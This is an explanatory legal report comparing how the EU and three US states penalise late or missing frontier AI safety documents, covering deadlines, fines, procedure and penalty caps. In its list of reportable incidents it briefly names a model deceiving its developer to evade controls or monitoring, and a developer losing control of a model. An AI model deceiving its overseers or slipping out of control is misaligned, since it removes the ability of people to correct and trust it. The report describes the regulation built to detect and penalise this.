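# Penalties for Late or Missing Frontier AI Safety Documentation in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

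## Which safety documents does the law require, and when are they due?

Frontier AI safety documentation means the frameworks, model reports, risk summaries and incident reports that the law requires developers of the most capable AI models to write, file or publish. The European Union and California already require such documents, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. The documents cover what a model can do, what serious harm it could contribute to, how the developer tested for that harm, and what went wrong once the model was in use.

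In the United States, these documents began as voluntary pledges. In *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". While the documents were voluntary, a company that published a thin framework, or none, did not violate any law specific to these documents.

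Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That broader bill would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, dropped the audits and gave companies 15 days to report. New York adopted the 72-hour deadline in the final version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adopted both the 72-hour deadline and the audits in a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

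The EU has similar requirements under its AI Act, a general statute on artificial intelligence. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who has to write them

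All three states use the same two definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In California and New York, computing power that a company intends to use also counts, so its duties can begin before the training run ends. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes that mark during one year therefore becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January of the next.

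Few companies meet the test. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever its offices are.

The EU's strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The definition does not depend on revenue. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code discussed below, assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will fall under these duties, but warns that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years.

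### California

California's central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must publish on its website and comply with. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, when it brings in outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

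The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a contact channel, the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and similar details. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish at launch, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information. Using a model inside the company or giving it to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as deployment.

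Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The developer may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, so a regulator must know which schedule applies before deciding that a summary is late.

Incident reports are due sooner. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

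Most mishaps with AI models will never start either clock. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

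Only the deception case can arise before anyone has suffered harm.

### New York and Illinois

Both later laws copy most of California's text, but some of the differences affect deadlines. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a slow internal investigation does not postpone the deadline. A developer that wants to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months needs the office's agreement, which California does not require. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. California's text does not include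 those words, which could matter in a dispute over whether a document is complete.

New York also requires its own disclosure statement, which lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons and contains no safety analysis. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The company must renew it every two years, or earlier if the ownership of the model or the reported facts change.

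The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires incident reports within 72 hours, but they must go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Illinois requires a disclosure statement too, renewed every year. The framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. From the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, so a missing document in one of those categories should become public.

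### The European Union

EU law involves six kinds of document, and only one of them is meant for the general public.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires technical documentation describing how the provider trained and tested a model and what its evaluations found. The requirement applies to general-purpose models broadly, and the documentation must cover more for those with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the provider draws up the documentation, keeps it current and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Because the provider does not file it anywhere, the duty can go unmet for months without anyone outside the company noticing.

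Article 53 also requires the provider to publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. This is the only public document of the six, and it deals more with data sources than with safety risks.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The provider must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

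The EU documents closest to the American ones are the safety framework and the Model Report, which are set out in the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties, but Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* points out that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must still meet all the Act's duties and show compliance in some other way.

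Signatories must confirm their framework, meaning adopt it in final form, by four weeks after the Article 52 notice or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever is earlier. If a company sends its notice on 1 June and plans to launch on 1 July, the deadline is 17 June, two weeks before launch, because that is earlier than 29 June, four weeks after the notice. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

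The Model Report is the longer and more revealing document. A signatory must explain in it why it considers the model's risks acceptable, give the results of its evaluations with random samples of inputs and outputs, describe its safeguards and their limits, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. The signatory must submit the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. A model can therefore be on sale for about three weeks before the regulator sees the full test results. California has no comparable extension for its transparency report, which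 is far shorter.

Signatories must also update the Model Report when its central justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to an already assessed model. Any update must reach the AI Office within five business days of its confirmation.

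The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach as 5 days. The code allows 10 days for a death. The EU's list of reportable incidents is much wider than California's, since serious injury to one person can be enough to require a report.

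Almost none of the EU documentation reaches the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when that is needed to reduce risks. Under the American laws, companies publish the framework and the transparency report on a website, and may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Incident reports and internal-use summaries stay confidential. Anyone can therefore check on launch day whether a company has published the transparency report California requires, while normally only the company and the AI Office know whether a Model Report was submitted on time.

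### The duties in one table

For New York and Illinois the table lists only what differs from California.

| Law | Document | Recipient | Deadline | Covered companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | Public | Since 1 January 2026; review at least yearly | Large frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | Changed framework, with justification | Public | 30 days after a material change | Large frontier developers |
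| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | Before or at deployment | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only |
| California SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Large frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | All frontier developers |
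| California SB 53 | Warning of imminent danger to life or limb | Police or other suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery | All frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | All frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Same office | Every three months, or a schedule that the office accepts | Large frontier developers |
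| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement | Same office | Before operating in the state; renewal every two years | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois Act | Frontier AI framework | Public | From 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois Act | Critical safety incident report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after reasonable belief | All frontier developers |
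| Illinois Act | Disclosure statement | Emergency management agency | From 1 January 2027; yearly renewal | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois Act | Audit report | Public, agency and attorney general (redacted) | 30 days after receipt; yearly audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation | AI Office | On request; always up to date | Providers of general-purpose models |
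| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Public | When the model goes on the EU market | Providers of general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notice of reaching the threshold | Commission | Without delay, two weeks at most | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework | AI Office | Confirmation within four weeks of the notice and two weeks before market; access five business days later | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
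| EU Code of Practice | Model Report | AI Office | By market launch; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident report | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories with systemic-risk models |

### Fines and civil penalties

A company that breaks these duties risks a financial penalty in all four jurisdictions, but the process differs. In the EU, the Commission investigates, decides whether the company broke the rules, and sets the fine itself. A company that disagrees has to challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

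The state laws instead provide for a civil penalty, which requires a court ruling first. In California, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue the company, and must persuade a court that a violation took place before a judge can order payment. Neither kind of sanction is criminal.

New York and Illinois make one exception, for the disclosure statement. If a company operates a frontier model without a current statement on file, the New York office or the Illinois agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing.

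## How does the EU fine a provider for missing documentation?

The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for a missing safety document under the same general power that covers every other breach of their duties under the AI Act. The Act has no separate penalty for missing documents. Four articles apply: *Article 101* on fines, *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on model evaluations, and *Article 93* on the measures that the Commission can ask a provider to take.

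### The four grounds for a fine

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of four things:

- broke a relevant provision of the Act;
- failed to supply a document or information that the Commission had requested under Article 91, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
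- failed to take a measure that the Commission had requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four, so a provider that refuses to hand over a document risks as large a fine as one that never wrote it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

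Article 101 does not define intent or negligence. A provider that decides to skip its technical documentation clearly acts intentionally. One that forgets, because nobody in the company had the job of writing it, would probably be negligent, since the duties are public and these companies employ lawyers to follow them. The requirement of intent or negligence mainly protects a provider that took reasonable care but still failed to comply, for instance because the Commission's filing system broke down on the day of the deadline.

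A single missing document can give the Commission more than one ground for a fine. A provider that puts a model on the EU market without writing the technical documentation that Article 53 requires has broken the Act, even if nobody has asked to see the document. If the Commission then requests the documentation under Article 91 and receives nothing, the provider has also failed to comply with a request. If the provider instead sends documentation that leaves out unfavourable test results, its answer is incomplete or misleading, which Article 101 treats in the same way as a failure to comply.

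The provider could also reply truthfully that the document does not exist, then argue that it had answered the request correctly and in full, which would leave only the original breach. A provider that lacks a document thus has a legal reason to admit it early. Article 101 does not settle whether a provider that triggers two grounds for a fine faces one maximum or two.

Failing to submit a Model Report is not in itself one of the four grounds for a fine, because the requirement comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission would have to show that the provider had neglected a duty in the Act, such as the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and could use the missing report as evidence. If the Commission asks for an existing Model Report, however, a signatory cannot withhold it on the ground that the code is voluntary, because Article 91 covers documentation drawn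 up under Articles 53 and 55 and any further information needed to assess compliance.

### Can a provider ignore a "simple" request?

The AI Office titled its first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

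The title matters because "simple request" has a fixed meaning in EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the Commission can fine it only for a wrong or misleading reply. Before the Commission can fine a company for not answering, it must adopt a formal decision ordering the company to supply the information. If the AI Act worked the same way, a provider could leave the August letters unanswered without being fined.

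The wording of the Act suggests that the Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply with a request for information even if the request was not made by formal decision. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". The second ground for fines in Article 101 covers any failure to comply with such a request and does not mention a formal decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore warns clients that failing to comply may itself lead to a fine.

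A provider could contest a fine for not replying to a request for information. Article 91 requires the request to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not about fines for failing to reply, whereas Article 92 requires a request for access to a model to mention the fine for not providing access. The provider could argue that the legislators left out failure to reply on purpose, or that the Commission cannot fairly fine a company for something the Commission's letter did not warn about, especially when the letter used a title that means "voluntary" elsewhere in EU law.

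That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 101, whose words about failing to comply with a request would have no purpose if only wrong answers could lead to a fine. The better reading is that the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a simple request, although the title and the missing warning might persuade a court to reduce the fine. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by sending a second letter that expressly warns of a fine for not replying.

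### From the first request to the court

Most disputes over documents should end before any formal step. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those talks are not sufficient. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". These are statements of policy, so a provider cannot defend itself by pointing out that the AI Office skipped the informal talks.

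If the talks fail and a provider whose model has systemic risk still has no finished technical documentation, the Commission can send a request under Article 91. The request states its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information required and sets a deadline. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before this request, and again before asking for access to the model or for corrective measures.

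If the reply is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, but it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the EU's member states. Article 92 allows an evaluation to check a provider's compliance only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so withholding documents can lead to a much more intrusive inspection.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how intrusive its evaluations of a model can be. The Commission must request access by a formal decision that specifies the technical means and the time limit. It can ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Commission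 may appoint outside experts after checking their independence, including any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

Under Article 93, the Commission may also ask the provider to comply with Article 53, which in this case means completing the documentation. If the provider does not, the Commission can fine it on the third ground. The same clause covers Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but not Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission therefore cannot use this clause to request a missing incident report. It can still fine the provider for the breach, or request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

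A provider of a model with systemic risk can try to end the matter by offering commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the procedure in EU competition law that lets a company promise changes without a finding that it broke the law. Commitments are less useful in a dispute only about documentation, because they have to address a systemic risk.

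When the Commission is considering a fine, it opens proceedings under the Implementing Regulation. The regulation does not require it to take the earlier steps first. For example, if a provider had never published its summary of training content, the Commission could see the breach for itself and open proceedings at once.

The Commission may order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. A missing document can make that finding easy, but it does not make the case urgent, so the Commission would also need some sign that the model was dangerous. A provider might also contest the Commission's power to order interim measures.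 Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention them, and the Act authorised the Commission to make detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, which is a weak basis for an order that stops sales.

After opening proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. The draft regulation of March 2026 set a minimum of 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The response can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes that serve only as evidence, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. The provider can ask for more time if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons.

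The provider may see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. The Commission normally shows the rest of the file, unredacted, only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the provider. These advisers may not tell the provider what they read. If they think the provider needs a particular document for its defence, they have one week to ask for a version it can see. Neither the provider nor its advisers may see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

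These rules also protect confidential information that the provider has handed over. A company that claims confidentiality may have to justify the claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If it does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, it must tell the company, which then has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the material. Safety documentation can contain details of a model's weaknesses, so a provider has good reason to meet these deadlines even while it disputes the fine.

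The Commission then adopts a decision that imposes a fine or, if it finds no grounds for one, closes the proceedings. It can reopen closed proceedings, for example if the provider breaks its binding commitments, the closure rested on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The provider can challenge that decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and can cancel, reduce or raise it. Once the decision becomes final, the Commission has five years to enforce payment. Any step to collect the money restarts the five-year period, and the period pauses while the provider still has time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement.

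No rule sets a deadline for the Commission to finish a case. Christoph looks for a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. A separate five-year limit applies to imposing a fine.

### How large can the fine be?

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million.

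| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

The percentage is of the provider's total worldwide revenue, including revenue from products unrelated to AI. For small companies, the maximum fine can approach or exceed a year's revenue. Article 101 sets no lower cap for them, so they have to rely on the rule that fines must be proportionate.

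Article 101 does not specify whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group, or which year's turnover counts. Either point can change the maximum fine a great deal. Christoph's calculation that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes that the parent's turnover counts. As for the year, the article refers to the "preceding" financial year without saying what it precedes. If a provider with a turnover of €2 billion in 2025 and €8 billion in 2026 broke the rules in 2026 and was fined in 2027, the maximum would be €60 million based on the year before the breach, or €240 million based on the year before the decision. Under similar wording in EU competition law, the year before the decision normally counts.

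When setting a fine within the maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate, effective and dissuasive. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a starting percentage or a tariff for particular breaches, so a provider cannot look up the fine for a document that is a month late. Duration should count heavily in these cases, since the breach continues until the document exists. Gravity will depend on what the document would have revealed. Missing results from tests for biological weapons risks are more serious than a missing entry about a model's licence.

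Commitments made under the Code of Practice can reduce the fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account, along with any commitments it has made binding under Article 93. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, it "may" treat commitments "implemented in line with" the code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. Because of the word "implemented", signing the code without following it would probably do little to reduce a fine. A signatory that never sent its Model Report is unlikely to get a reduction for having promised to send it, though it might get one for the parts of the code it had followed.

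Under the guidelines, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, and signatories will benefit from "increased trust". A provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties in that chapter.

Non-signatories can be fined on the same grounds as signatories, up to the same maximum. They must report their compliance measures to the AI Office, and the guidelines expect them to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a point-by-point gap analysis against the code. They may also receive more requests for information and model access throughout each model's life, and a missing or careless answer to any of these requests can lead to a fine. In May 2026, Christoph named Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

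### Can the Commission charge by the day?

EU regulators often use periodic penalty payments, which keep growing until a company complies with an order. They suit a missing document because the company can stop the payments by producing it. Article 101 mentions them once, in the sentence on how to set the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment".

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not create a power to impose them. The sentence that grants the Commission its power covers only fines, and so does the paragraph on review by the Court. The Implementing Regulation also refers to periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits, but the Commission cannot use a procedural regulation to give itself a new sanction. It adopted those rules under a paragraph that authorises it to regulate the procedure for decisions on fines.

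Another part of the Act gives the AI Office this power when it supervises AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models underneath. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act, allows the AI Office to carry out on-site inspections and impose fines and periodic penalty payments, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office supervises systems built on a model from the same company or group, and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

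The wording of the new *Article 75c* supports the distinction. It lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase a "fine or periodic penalty payment", whereas Article 101 refers only to a fine. The legislators therefore knew how to provide for periodic payments but did not do so for model providers. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model could face periodic payments for breaching its duties for the chatbot, but not for missing technical documentation for the model.

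A provider that pays its fine but still withholds the document therefore does not automatically owe more. The Commission would have to bring a second case, and the provider would again have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. New York and Illinois can impose daily penalties over the disclosure statement, which is a much less important document.

### Taking the model off the market

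For many providers, the threat of losing the EU market will matter more than the fine. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A restriction could keep certain versions or functions out of the EU. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers customers who already have the model. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can carry out all three by blocking EU users, but one that has published the weights cannot get downloaded copies back.

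The article requires only that these requests be "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce providers' obligations generally, according to the unofficial copy on Springlex. On that reading, the Commission could use them against a provider that persistently refuses to produce its documentation. It would have to explain why a milder step, such as a request to complete the documents, was not enough. The Commission has presented these powers as a last resort. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

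If a provider earns 20% of its worldwide turnover from a model's sales in the EU, a full withdrawal costs it revenue equal to the maximum fine, 3% of turnover, after about 55 days. At 10%, it takes about 110 days. Unlike a fine, which is a single payment, the loss continues for as long as the model stays off the market.

The Commission has weaker means of enforcing such a request. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, identifies the fine under Article 101 as the consequence of ignoring the request. The maximum is again 3% of turnover, and there are no periodic payments on top. A provider with large EU sales could in theory find it cheaper to pay the fine and keep selling, at least until the Commission completed another case against it.

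## What civil penalties do California, New York and Illinois set?

California allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These caps are fixed dollar amounts, whereas the EU ties its maximum fine to turnover. In each state, a company with $600 million in revenue therefore faces the same maximum as one with $100 billion for the same missing document.

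### California's four grounds

California's penalty rule is two sentences long. It appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, an online copy of the statute, and makes a large frontier developer liable if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework;
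- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The statute lets a court order at most $1 million, and a minor violation should cost less. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described this maximum to fellow legislators as "a penalty of $1 million per violation", according to a CalMatters hearing transcript.

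The rule on documents covers the framework, any changed version of it, the transparency report and the confidential summaries of internal-use risks. Because the rule uses the word "compliant", a company can be liable even if it publishes a document. For example, leaving the required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments out of a transparency report breaks the same rule as publishing nothing, although a court should treat the omission as less severe.

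Redactions can also make a document non-compliant if the company doesn't explain them. A company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written shortly before the bill passed.

California's penalty section does not require intent or negligence, whereas the European Commission must find one or the other before it can fine a provider. A company that forgot to publish its transparency report is as liable as one that refused, and its honest mistake can matter only when the court decides how severe the violation was. The law makes a good-faith exception only for false statements, and only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances.

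Because a company must comply with its own framework, its voluntary promises become legal duties. If a framework promises a detailed risk report within 30 days of every launch and the company takes 60, the company has broken the law, even though no statute requires that report. The committee's analysis quotes a letter from Anthropic, which supported the bill, listing public accountability for such commitments among the bill's benefits. A company can limit its liability by promising less. A company that never publishes a framework would be liable only for the missing document, because it has no commitments to break.

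The section does not explain how to measure severity, so a California judge would have to decide which factors matter, such as how long the document was missing and what it would have revealed.

### Smaller developers escape the penalty

All three penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million faces no penalty under these sections if it fails to publish its transparency report, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk.

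A fast-growing company can fall into this gap. If it had revenue of $400 million last year and earns $2 billion this year, it remains a smaller developer until 1 January. If it loses control of a frontier model in November and someone dies as a result, it would have to report the incident, but the penalty for failing to report would not apply to it. It is unclear under the laws whether the company would owe a penalty from January if it still had not reported the incident.

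New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer for misleading the public about either its models' catastrophic risks or its framework, because the state's penalty section refers to the whole subdivision on false statements. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) says New York has no way to enforce the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk against frontier developers, but that is correct only for the smaller ones.

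California's legislators chose this limit deliberately. According to the committee's analysis, the two tiers place stricter duties on better-resourced companies and keep basic duties for the rest. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups objected that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The gap probably covers few companies, since training runs of this size are expensive, but it could include a well-funded start-up that has little revenue yet.

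### How California's maximum fell to $1 million

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first offence and 30% for a repeat. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so these caps would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. The penalties would have applied only when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so missing paperwork alone would not have triggered them.

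Its successor, SB 53, initially set no penalty amount, and an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the civil penalty as "unspecified". A later version set tiered penalties that rose with the type of violation, up to a maximum of $10 million. Amendments dated 5 September 2025 replaced the tiers with the single maximum of $1 million.

The only reason the committee gives for the cut is that legislators wanted "to address opposition concerns". It gives the same reason for dropping the independent audits planned from 2030, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and limiting some categories of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. The analysis does not explain why legislators chose $1 million, but it calls the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

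After the cut, the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that $1 million was still excessive for a possible "paperwork error" and could punish developers who had acted in good faith. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation and wanted the state to pursue only material failures.

The $1 million figure is a maximum, and the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation. They overlooked both points when they complained about the amount. Their objection about small mistakes was stronger, because the section contains no exception for them. A transparency report that omits one of the model's supported languages does not comply, even if an attorney general is unlikely to sue over it. The Legislature passed the bill without the changes they requested.

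### How New York's maximum fell to $3 million

New York's original RAISE Act set maximum penalties ten times as high. It allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), a copy of the old penalty section in a legal database. The attorney general could also ask a court to declare that the company had broken the law, or to issue an injunction ordering it to do or stop doing something.

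The Legislature passed that version in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul then threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's law. She had considerable bargaining power because a New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, with the changes both sides have agreed on.

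Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached such a deal. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, and legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026. The amendment passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and she signed it later that month. The compromise took most of its text from California's law but kept a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, which California's law lacks.

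The original act's $10 million and $30 million penalties will never apply, because the amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, postponed the act to 1 January 2027 and repeals its text on the same day. The old figures still appear online under section 1422. In the new version, section 1422 covers reporting, and the penalties are in section 1427.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) repeats California's four grounds almost word for word. The attorney general may sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. A developer may argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. That argument would not excuse a missing document, because the duty to publish does not depend on who caused any harm.

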